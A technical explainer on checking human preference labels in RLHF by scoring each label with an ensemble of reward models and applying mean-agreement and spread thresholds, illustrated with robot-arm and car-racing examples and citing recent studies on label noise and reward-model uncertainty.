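# Checking human preference labels with an ensemble of reward models: mean and spread thresholds

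## Preference labels, reward models and the ways a label can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one. In RLHF, people compare examples of behaviour, and a second model learns from their answers to score behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists applications from chatbots and image generators to games and robots.

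People sometimes choose the wrong response when they label a comparison, and some comparisons have no clear right answer. One way to find doubtful labels is to train several reward models and compare each label with their predictions.

### From a comparison to a policy

A robot arm has to set a cup of water on a table, and a person watches two short clips of it trying. In clip A the arm moves slowly and the cup lands upright. In clip B the arm moves fast and knocks the cup over. The person says A is better, and that answer is a preference label. A reward model is a neural network that learns from many such labels to give preferred behaviour higher scores. The policy, which chooses the arm's movements, then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The improved policy produces new clips, people label some of them, and the cycle repeats.

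Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran this loop on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds. The annotator could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. A full run used 50 million steps of play and 6,800 labels, which took roughly nine hours at 750 labels an hour. The labelled clips covered less than 1% of what the policy did, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. A mistaken label can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the two clips it compares.

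With a chatbot, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the preferred reply may also be wrong, only less so than the other. Annotators often answer on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a choice between A and B before training.

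### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Most RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two options, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards over all its moments, while a chatbot reply's score is usually a single number. The predicted probability that one option is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 50%, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

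Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, the values are swapped if they chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model scores the careful clip (A) at 2.0 and the spill (B) at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives A a probability of 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the label is A, and 1.70 if the annotator pressed the wrong button and the label is B. Each label pulls on the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the person did not choose. On an easy pair like this one, the wrong label therefore pulls about four and a half times as hard as the right one (0.82 against 0.18).

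Ibarz and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, so they replaced each predicted probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. No answer then counted as less than 5% likely. This limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

### Why train several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task with different random starts, data order or data samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. They used the full data for every model because, they argued, models trained on less of it perform worse.

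Such small changes matter because many different sets of neural network weights fit the same labels about equally well. The models tend to give similar scores where the labels determine the answer, but elsewhere they extrapolate differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested ten independently trained reward models on the same replies in chat, safety and reasoning tasks and found differences too large to dismiss as superficial noise.

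There is an obvious limit here. Models that share their training labels, and often the pretrained network underneath, can share their mistakes too.

### Slips, close calls and real differences

A debatable label is one whose correctness is in doubt, and the doubt can have three quite different sources.

The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip. The annotator sees the cup fall over in clip B, means to choose A, and presses B. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss fatigue, boredom and the order of questions among the factors that make answers less reliable. The annotator would correct the label if asked again when alert.

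A preference label is less reliable when the two clips are close in quality. Suppose the arm sets the cup down upright in both clips, but a centimetre further left in one of them. The annotator has to choose one, and might choose the other tomorrow. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge matched the human choice about half the time when its two scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

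Wrong labels on close calls can affect a reward model more than wrong labels on clear ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a chatbot dataset before training a reward model on it. The resulting model changed its preferred reply on 23% of comparisons when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, and on 40% when they were on the closest pairs, which was nearly as bad as reversing half of all labels at random.

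The third source is a real difference in values or criteria. Suppose the arm in clip A works slowly and keeps the table dry, while the arm in clip B finishes in half the time but spills a few drops. A user who wants speed will prefer B, and one who wants a dry table will prefer A. Each would give the same answer every time, and neither has made a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in their games and distinguished it from mislabelling. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the annotator punished the character's death, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Those labels expressed what the annotator wanted, but they were wrong by the standard of the game.

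How common each source is depends heavily on the material. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases in which one person rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It attributes 25 of these to the absence of any real preference. For example, one annotator rated the same "Hello" and its polite reply 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases the person seemed to have weighed different considerations each time, and only four looked like confusion about the task or careless reading. The sample is small, includes only inconsistent answers, and consists of single ratings rather than comparisons. Still, the results suggest that carelessness is a minor part of the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise traces most disagreement between annotators to taste and unclear tasks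 rather than to error.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be unsure about a pair because it has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because people's answers to that pair vary (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty. They can also make estimates of aleatoric uncertainty more precise, but they don't remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026) attributes epistemic uncertainty to training on a finite dataset drawn from the enormous range of possible language.

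An ensemble helps to separate the two. The usual tool is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is: one bit for a fair coin, zero for a certainty. If $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to A, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the ensemble, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \left[H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p_i)}\right] + \overline{H(p_i)}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The bracket is the part that comes from differences between the models, and the last term is the average uncertainty within each model. *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which pairs to send to an annotator, uses the last term as a sign that the pair itself is ambiguous.

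Suppose four reward models compare two pairs of clips. In the first pair, the cup lands in almost the same place in both clips, and all four models give A a probability of 50%. In the second, the arm uses a grip that never appeared in training, and two models give A 95% while the other two give it 5%. For both pairs, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is one bit. Ambiguity accounts for the whole bit in the first pair but only 0.29 bits in the second, where differences between the models account for the other 0.71. Labelling more clips with the new grip should reduce those differences, but labelling more near-identical placements would only confirm that people are split.

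As Kaufmann and colleagues warn, a developer who sends annotators the pairs with the highest average entropy is selecting the questions that people find hardest to answer.

Both kinds of uncertainty concern the pair before anyone has answered, so neither describes a slip, which is an unlikely answer to a pair that may be clear. Finding a slip requires comparing the prediction with the label.

### How often labels are wrong

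In their 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human annotators. Noise at that level did little harm in most of the games but significant damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Language-model papers usually report how often annotators agree, not how often they make mistakes. Coste and colleagues cite a typical range of 60 to 75% agreement, from studies published between 2019 and 2023. Agreement rates and mistake rates are not directly comparable. If every pair had a right answer and each annotator missed it independently with probability $e$, two annotators would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The Atari mistake rates would then correspond to agreement of about 82 to 90%, and 60 to 75% agreement would correspond to individual mistake rates of roughly 15 to 28%. But close calls and differences of opinion lower agreement without anyone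 making a mistake, so converting agreement into mistake rates this way probably overstates how often annotators are wrong.

More recent agreement figures vary widely. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% on 300 samples, while independent annotators in *ReFigBench* agreed on only 59.1% of overlapping judgements. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of chatbot comparisons when a tie was also a possible answer. Jha also found that expert and crowd majorities diverged about as often when the two chatbots were far apart in overall quality as when they were closely matched. Close calls alone would not explain this, although individual pairs of replies may still have been close even when the chatbots were far apart overall. These studies used different tasks and answer scales, so it is hard to infer a trend over time.

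*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent measurement for checking labels, because it compares people's labels with verified ones, which a careful check has confirmed or corrected. Annotators working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, though the verified label on a subjective pair is still somebody's opinion.

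Some disagreements between human labels and a programmed reward are too frequent to be explained by careless mistakes. In two datasets for a simulated robot hand, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that 60% and 55% of human labels contradict the programmed reward. Random labels would contradict it about half the time, so unless the samples were small, the annotators were probably judging by something other than that reward.

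### Which labels deserve a second look

Checking every label by hand is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that carefully annotating one pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes ten seconds to five minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. At that team's pace, checking each sample once would take about two to three years.

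Leaving preference labels unchecked is risky, partly because wrong labels can damage a reward model while barely changing its accuracy, the usual test. In Wu's experiments, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies. For the larger model, the gap halved when about 33% of the labels were reversed.

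Reward models can help select which labels to recheck. In the large-scale stage of their work, Liu and colleagues accepted every label that their best reward model gave a probability above 50% and had language models re-annotate only the rest. An ensemble also shows how much the models disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scored a preference dataset with ten reward models and found that their average contradicted the human label on about 25% of pairs. On some of the remaining pairs the average only barely supported the label, and on some the ten models differed widely.

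A simple 50% cut-off would pass all of those remaining labels, including one that several of the ten models reject. A developer who can re-check only a fraction of the labels therefore has to set a minimum level of support from the ensemble and a maximum difference between its members.

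## Scoring a label with an ensemble: the mean and the spread

Each reward model turns the user's answer into one probability. The developer computes the average and standard deviation of those probabilities in a few lines of code, then applies both limits to the results.

### From an answer to two numbers

Suppose a user compares two clips of the robot arm and chooses one. Reward model $m$ scores both clips. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the label likelihood, which is the probability that this model gives to the answer the user actually chose:

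$$\ell_m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_m(\text{chosen}) - r_m(\text{rejected}))}}$$

If the model scores the chosen clip at 3.1 and the other at 0.8, the difference is 2.3 and the label likelihood is 0.91. If the user had chosen the other clip, the same scores would have given a likelihood of 0.09.

With $M$ models in the ensemble, mean agreement is the average label likelihood, and spread is its standard deviation:

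$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m \qquad\qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\ell_m - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check of this kind for a car-racing game, where a user compares short clips from a learned simulator. It averages the ensemble's probabilities that the first clip is better, whichever clip the user chose, and measures how far that average is from the user's label, which is 1 if they preferred the first clip and 0 if they preferred the second. For these plain labels, the distance is one minus mean agreement. The spread equals the spread of the agreement scores, because replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ doesn't change the standard deviation.

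Graded labels need more care because a prediction can favour the chosen clip too strongly. In the car-racing experiments, users also say whether they chose a clip for safety. Preferring the first clip for safety gives a label of 1, while an ordinary preference for it, say because the car covers more road, gives 0.75. A model trained on these labels should predict about 75% for an ordinary preference, so a prediction of 95% is 0.20 away from the label.

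### Four labels, five models

The table shows four preference labels and the likelihood that each of five reward models gives them.

| Label | Label likelihoods | Mean agreement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.12, 0.08, 0.15, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.95, 0.20, 0.85, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

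Label A fits what all five models learned from other labels. The models agree just as closely on label B, but they favour the clip the user rejected. This is the pattern we would expect if the user picked the wrong clip by accident, but it would also appear if the models shared a mistake or the user was judging by something the models had not learned.

For label C, three models strongly favour the user's choice and two favour the other clip, so the mean of 0.64 doesn't represent any single model's prediction. A split like this usually means that the training labels don't determine how to judge this kind of pair, perhaps because the arm is using an unfamiliar grip. The split is only weak evidence about whether the user was right.

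Every model's agreement with label D is close to 0.5, and the opposite answer would have had a mean agreement of 0.49. The two clips may be almost equally good, or they may differ in a way that the models cannot detect.

The mean is needed to separate A from B or D, since all three have a spread of 0.02 or less. C has the same mean as a label that every model scored 0.64 and differs from it only in spread. The mean also limits the spread, which can never exceed $\sqrt{\bar{\ell}(1-\bar{\ell})}$. This limit is 0.50 at a mean of 0.50, 0.30 at 0.90 and 0.10 at 0.99, so a label with very high mean agreement cannot have a large spread.

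Some evidence suggests that the mean tracks whether labels are right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* sorts validation pairs by their average score difference over ten reward models, and compares the human labels with new ones from the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and may share some biases with the reward models, but the results for the three groups are much what labels B, D and A would suggest.

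### Scoring labels the models have not seen

These numbers can be badly misleading if the models trained on the label they are scoring. Suppose label B was in the training data of all five models. Each pass over the data moves their scores towards the user's answer, and a large network can memorize a single pair. The label likelihoods might rise from around 0.11 to 0.95 in every model, with a small spread, and B would look like label A.

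Reward models seem especially prone to memorising their training data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore made a single pass over about four million lower-quality samples before training on 350,000 better ones. But memorisation can be partial. The ten models in *Secrets of RLHF* had trained on the pairs they scored, and their average still contradicted many of the labels.

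One way to avoid the problem is to score each label before it enters the training data. Kazantzidis and colleagues train the ensemble on an initial set of error-free answers and then score each new answer during annotation, so the user can reconsider it immediately. But somebody has to produce the error-free set, and the reliability of the scores depends on which situations it covers. If it contains mostly straight road, the models have little basis for judging a sharp turn.

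A developer can score an existing dataset by cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with models trained on the others. *Confident Learning* (2019), an influential method for finding errors in classification datasets, takes such predictions as input. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) applies that method to image labels with four parts, so each model trains on three quarters of the images and scores the remaining quarter. A randomly chosen wrong label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 96.7% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is encouraging, but many preference pairs, unlike most images, have no right answer.

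Cross-fitting took four extra trainings of about six minutes each in the image experiments. An ensemble of five reward models would need 20 trainings, and each could take far longer. The developer should also keep pairs that share a prompt or a clip in the same part. Otherwise a model may have already learned a mistake about a clip from another pair that contains it.

The extra work may not always be worthwhile. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found that scoring examples a model had not trained on did not consistently improve detection on image and tabular data. For most methods other than confident learning, they preferred to score the training examples. Their most reliable method averaged a model's predictions over every pass through the data. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so the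 early predictions still contradict many of those labels.

This may transfer poorly to reward models trained for only one or two passes over the data. But during the first pass, a model computes its prediction for each pair just before learning from it. A developer who saves those predictions gets scores on unseen labels without extra computation, although the earliest ones come from a model that has barely started training.

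Some ensembles also train each model on only some of the labels. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), each label has an equal chance of getting a weight of 2 or 0 in each model's training, so each model skips about half of the labels. A developer could score each label with only the models that didn't train on it. With five models, about 81% of labels would have at least two such models, the minimum for computing a spread. The drawback is that each model learns from half as many labels, which Coste and colleagues wanted to avoid.

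### Spread on probabilities and spread on raw scores

Many papers on reward model ensembles measure spread on the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The two measures can rank the same labels in opposite orders.

Part of the difference comes from offsets, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Suppose one model scores two replies at 5 and 3, and another scores them at −1 and −3. Both models give the first reply an 88% probability of being preferred, so the standard deviation of the label likelihoods is zero, even though the raw scores for that reply have a standard deviation of 3.

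*Helping or Herding?* (2023) fixes the offset by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores. This pushes both models in the example towards scores of 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that developers often omit it, which can make the spread look much larger than it should. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, combines this penalty with a second one that keeps each ensemble member close to its own random starting weights, so that the members don't all settle on the same solution. Label likelihood doesn't need an offset correction, because subtracting one score from the other removes the offset.

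Subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale between models. If one model's score difference is 4 and another's is 8, their probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97%. The standard deviation is 2 for the differences but less than 0.01 for the probabilities. If the score differences are −1 and 1 instead, their standard deviation falls to 1, while that of the probabilities rises to 0.23. The standard deviation of the score differences therefore makes the first case look twice as uncertain as the second, even though the models favour opposite replies only in the second.

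The same reversal appears in real data. *Secrets of RLHF* gives the mean and standard deviation of the score difference for three example pairs. The last two columns here contain approximate conversions of these values to probabilities, calculated using the slope of the logistic curve at the mean.

| What the annotator preferred | Mean difference | Spread of difference | Approximate label likelihood | Approximate spread of likelihood |
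|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| One of two similar questions about running | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| A refusal to give a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The refusal has the largest spread on score differences and the smallest on probabilities. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* finds that, across the whole training set, the spread of the differences is larger for pairs with strongly negative or strongly positive means. A limit on that spread would therefore send many of the clearest pairs for re-checking. Probabilities suit a label check better because the check concerns which option the user should have chosen, not the size of the score difference.

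The mean also depends on whether we convert the score differences to probabilities before or after averaging them. For label C, averaging the five probabilities gives 0.64. Averaging the five score differences and then converting the result gives 0.72, because a very confident model has more influence on an average of scores than on an average of probabilities.

### How reliable the numbers are

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured how much reward models with identical settings can differ. They trained ten on about 50,000 preference pairs and used them to score the preferred replies in four test sets. The variance of a reply's score across the ten models ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every set, so at least half of the replies had a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. A gap of 1.7 points between two replies moves the predicted preference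 from 50% to about 85%. Offsets may account for some of the variance, but not all of it, because the difference between the preferred and rejected replies' scores also varied from model to model.

The ten models were not fully separate. Banerjee and Gopalan partly trained one complete model, attached nine more output layers to it, froze the shared network and then trained only the ten output layers. Ten complete models might have differed more. Some of the variation could also come from stopping training early. With the shared network frozen, each output layer's loss has no suboptimal local minima, so longer training would probably have brought the ten sets of predictions closer together. The spread therefore depends on how the developer trained the ensemble as well as on the pair, so a spread of 0.05 in one ensemble may not mean the same as 0.05 in another.

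*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of ways to estimate this kind of uncertainty. It tests four methods:

- 20 small output networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a shared language model
- 20 predictions from a single model with different parts of the network randomly switched off (dropout)
- one output layer with a mathematical estimate of the uncertainty in its weights (a Bayesian linear head)

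Each method gives a reply a score and a margin of error. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. The evaluation rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The experiments cover three training datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The Bayesian output layer performed best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. With a general-purpose model, the adapters and dropout did better than the frozen methods because they can change more of the network. Larger models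 brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability turn out to be the preferred ones. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was below 0.10 for all the methods. The margins of error were usually reliable too, but those of the 20 small networks became much less so on the largest general-purpose model.

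A gap of 0.10 is still large for a developer who wants to treat 0.90 and 0.85 differently. With that much error, answers with a mean agreement of 0.90 might be right only 80% of the time. Calibration matters less if the developer re-checks the labels with the lowest mean agreement, because the choice of labels then depends only on their order. *RewardUQ* also measures predictions on a curated benchmark and doesn't test how well the methods find wrong labels. Its rankings are therefore only an indirect guide to which ensemble would best check labels.

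### Ensemble size and cheaper substitutes

There is no standard ensemble size. Kazantzidis and colleagues use three small networks, while the language-model studies mostly use three to ten models, or up to 20 if the members share most of their weights.

A very small ensemble can miss a split. If the developer had trained only the first, third and fifth models in the example, label C would have had a mean agreement of 0.90 and a spread of 0.04, almost the same as label A. Suppose that 60% of training runs produce a model that scores the user's choice higher on this pair, and the rest produce one that scores it lower. The models in an ensemble would then all score the user's choice higher 22% of the time with three models, 8% with five and 0.6% with ten.

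The formula for the standard deviation also matters more in small ensembles. *RewardUQ* divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$, which makes the result 12% larger with five models and 22% larger with three. Label C's spread would be 0.36 instead of 0.32. A developer who reuses a spread limit from another project should check which formula that project used.

The main reason to keep ensembles small is the memory and training they require. Banerjee and Gopalan estimate that ten complete copies of their two-billion-parameter model would take up about 90 GB, whereas their shared version needs 9.34 GB, with only 2,048 weights in each extra output layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run three separate reward models during reinforcement learning because all three had to be in memory at once. Label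 checking needs less memory because the developer can run the models one after another and save their scores, but the developer still has to train every model.

Sharing a network makes the members less diverse. They all use the same internal representation of each reply, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may considerably limit how much they differ, so they also tried giving each member its own adapter. The adapter ensemble produced the best chatbot on a test of multi-turn conversation, scoring 4.35 against 4.20 for separate output layers on a shared network, with standard errors of about 0.1. The difference is small, and an ensemble that produces a better chatbot isn't necessarily better at checking labels.

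Sharing a network also makes it harder to keep labels unseen by the members that score them. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not work well, so they first trained the shared network on part of the preference data. Every member therefore starts from a network trained on those labels. To score a label fairly, a developer has to hold it out of the shared training as well as the training of the adapters and output layers.

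Another option is to use reward models that other people have already trained. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared two ways of removing doubtful labels before training a chatbot. In one, they trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and removed the labels with the lowest average score difference. In the other, they removed every label that a majority of six publicly available reward models rejected. A separate reward model then scored the finished chatbots, and on all four datasets the chatbot trained on labels cleaned with the public models had the higher average score. On HH-RLHF, for example, the averages were 7.29 with the public models, 6.33 with the eight purpose-trained models and 6.00 with no cleaning. Yeh and Li also used the language model GPT-4o to compare each chatbot's replies with those of a chatbot trained on the uncleaned data. Cleaning with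 the public models led to more wins and ties on three datasets, but the purpose-trained models did slightly better on the fourth (68% against 65%).

The eight purpose-trained models may have been at a disadvantage because they were scoring labels they had trained on. But the six public models were also among the best on a leaderboard, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from scoring unseen labels and how much from using better models. Public models also score on different scales and with different offsets, so a developer can combine their votes or probabilities, but an average of their raw scores would mean very little.

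## The acceptance rule: what each threshold catches

Once every label has a mean agreement and a spread, the developer sets a minimum mean, $t$, and a maximum spread, $s$. The acceptance check then takes a few lines:

```
for each preference label:
    scores = label likelihood from each reward model
    m      = mean(scores)
    sigma  = standard_deviation(scores)

    if m >= t and sigma <= s:
        accept the label
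    else:
        flag the label for re-checking
```

With $t = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, the four example labels come out as follows.

| Label | Mean agreement | Spread | Mean at least 0.6? | Spread at most 0.2? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | yes | yes | accepted |
| B | 0.11 | 0.02 | no | yes | flagged |
| C | 0.64 | 0.32 | yes | no | flagged |
| D | 0.51 | 0.01 | no | yes | flagged |

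Label B fails the mean threshold because all five models score the chosen clip lower than the other one. Label D fails it because the models score the two clips almost equally. Label C is the only one that passes the mean threshold but fails the spread limit.

If the user had given the opposite answer each time, each mean $m$ would become $1 - m$ and the spread would stay the same. B would then have a mean of 0.89 and pass, while A would fail. C and D would have means of 0.36 and 0.49 and still fail, so the check flags those pairs whichever clip the user chooses. A flag on C or D is therefore no evidence that the user made a mistake. The mean and spread are worth storing with the flag, because B probably needs a correction and C and D may not.

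If $t$ is above 0.5, at most one of the two answers to a pair can pass. Neither passes when the ensemble's average prediction lies between $1-t$ and $t$. This band runs from 40% to 60% at $t = 0.6$ and from 10% to 90% at $t = 0.9$. A higher threshold catches more wrong labels but also raises the false-flag rate. For example, a threshold of 0.9 flags every label with a mean agreement of 0.8, though about four in five of those labels are right if the ensemble is well calibrated.

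Neither threshold catches a mistake that the user and the models share. Suppose the arm in the chosen clip spilled water at the back of the table, out of the camera's view. The user can't see the spill, and neither could the people whose labels trained the models. All five models may agree with the user's wrong label, in which case it passes.

### When the spread limit has any effect

The two thresholds are not independent, because a label's mean limits its spread. That limit follows from the formula for the variance, which is the average of the squared likelihoods minus the square of their average. Each likelihood lies between 0 and 1, so its square cannot be larger than the likelihood itself, and the average of the squares cannot be larger than $m$. Therefore

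$$\sigma^2 = \overline{\ell^2} - m^2 \;\le\; m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

If the models' likelihoods for a label have mean $m$, their spread is at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and it reaches this maximum only if every model gives a likelihood of exactly 0 or 1. Above a mean of 0.5, the maximum falls as the mean rises, so a label that passes a mean threshold $t$ of at least 0.5 has a spread of at most $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. At $t = 0.9$ this is 0.3, so a spread limit of 0.3 or more never flags a label that passes the mean threshold.

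The maximum spread can be even lower in a small ensemble. With five models, the most divided label with a mean of 0.9 gets 1.0 from four models and 0.5 from the fifth, for a spread of only 0.20. If the fifth score were any lower, the mean would drop below 0.9. The table shows the largest spread possible for a label that passes the mean threshold.

| Mean threshold $t$ | Three models | Five models | Any number of models |
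|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When a developer combines $t = 0.95$ with a spread limit of 0.1 and five models, only the mean threshold has any effect. The spread limit matters much more at moderate values of $t$. With $t = 0.6$, $s = 0.2$ and the five models of the example, it can flag labels with means between 0.6 and 0.9, because above 0.9 the spread of five scores can't exceed 0.2. In a very large ensemble, the upper end of this range rises to about 0.96.

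Even when the models agree closely, a label with a modest mean may well be wrong. If all five models give a label a likelihood of 0.65, it passes with a spread of zero, but about a third of such labels would be wrong even if the ensemble were perfectly calibrated. A label can also pass when one model disagrees with the rest. If four models give it 0.7 and one gives it 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the spread is 0.2, which just meets both thresholds. To rule out such disagreement, a developer would also have to set a minimum for the lowest likelihood.

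### A driving system that asks for reasons

The check in the car-racing experiments is part of a larger system in which users give reasons for their preferences. Its designers, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), also studied such reasons in a simpler setting. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, they had an agent cross a small grid with water on it. Before an unfamiliar move, the agent proposed two actions. The user said which was better and gave a warning if either led into the water. The team ran 1,000 simulated training runs of each method with an error-free simulated user. In the more cautious setting, the agent entered the water at least once in 6.1% of runs with plain preferences and 3.4% with warnings. The figure fell to 2.0% when each warning also prompted questions about other moves from the same spot.

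That system trains the policy directly on the user's answers, so it has no ensemble of reward models to check them. The researchers assume that users answer correctly and leave out cases where people might reasonably differ. When 40 people trained a real robot on the same task, every question had a known right answer, so the researchers could count each person's incorrect answers and exclude the two people with the most. For less clear-cut tasks, they suggest giving less weight to answers that contradict similar ones, or asking doubtful questions again later, but they did not test either idea.

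The driving system does have a reward model. To build it, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives in a car-racing game, including some deliberate trips onto the grass. They used the recordings to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the driver will see after each action. A user then drove for about five minutes inside the simulator, where leaving the road did no harm.

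The software cut those drives into clips of 20 time steps and showed the user random pairs. For each pair, the user said whether each clip was safe, and chose the better one only if both were. The user could skip a pair if the simulator had produced garbled images or the answer was unclear. Answering took an average of 7.9 seconds per pair, compared with 7.4 seconds for preferences without reasons. The best model needed 500 answers.

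The reward model trained on these answers then guided the car. At each planning step, the software simulated 15 sequences of actions, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and carried out its first four actions before planning again.

The graded labels reflect the user's reasons. A label is 1 or 0 when only one clip is safe, 0.75 or 0.25 when both are safe and the user prefers one, and 0.5 when the clips are equally good or both unsafe. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, compared this scheme with one that gave every preference full weight. With graded labels, the car spent almost no time on the grass or kerb, compared with 6.3% of its time with full weights. It also drove less ambitiously, and its average game score was 2,097 instead of 2,423.

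That conference paper describes the system without an acceptance check. The team added the check in the longer version. It accepts a user's label if the label is close enough to the ensemble's average prediction and the spread of the predictions is small enough. Otherwise, the software prompts the user to look again. The researchers tried the check only after the main experiments, on labels they had corrupted themselves, and they don't report a detection rate. The design is specific enough to analyse, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

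### Which driving mistakes the check can catch

For a plain label of 1, requiring the label to be within 0.1 of the average prediction is the same as setting $t = 0.9$. Graded labels are more complicated because different mistakes move the label by different amounts. The table assumes the ensemble predicts the right label exactly, so the last column is the distance the check would measure.

| Mistake | Right label | Recorded label | Distance |
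|---|---|---|---|
| The user marks the unsafe clip as safe and the safe one as unsafe | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both clips are safe, but the user picks the worse one | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The user picks the right clip but overlooks that the other is unsafe | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The user calls two safe clips equal when one is better | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The user names the wrong hazard | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

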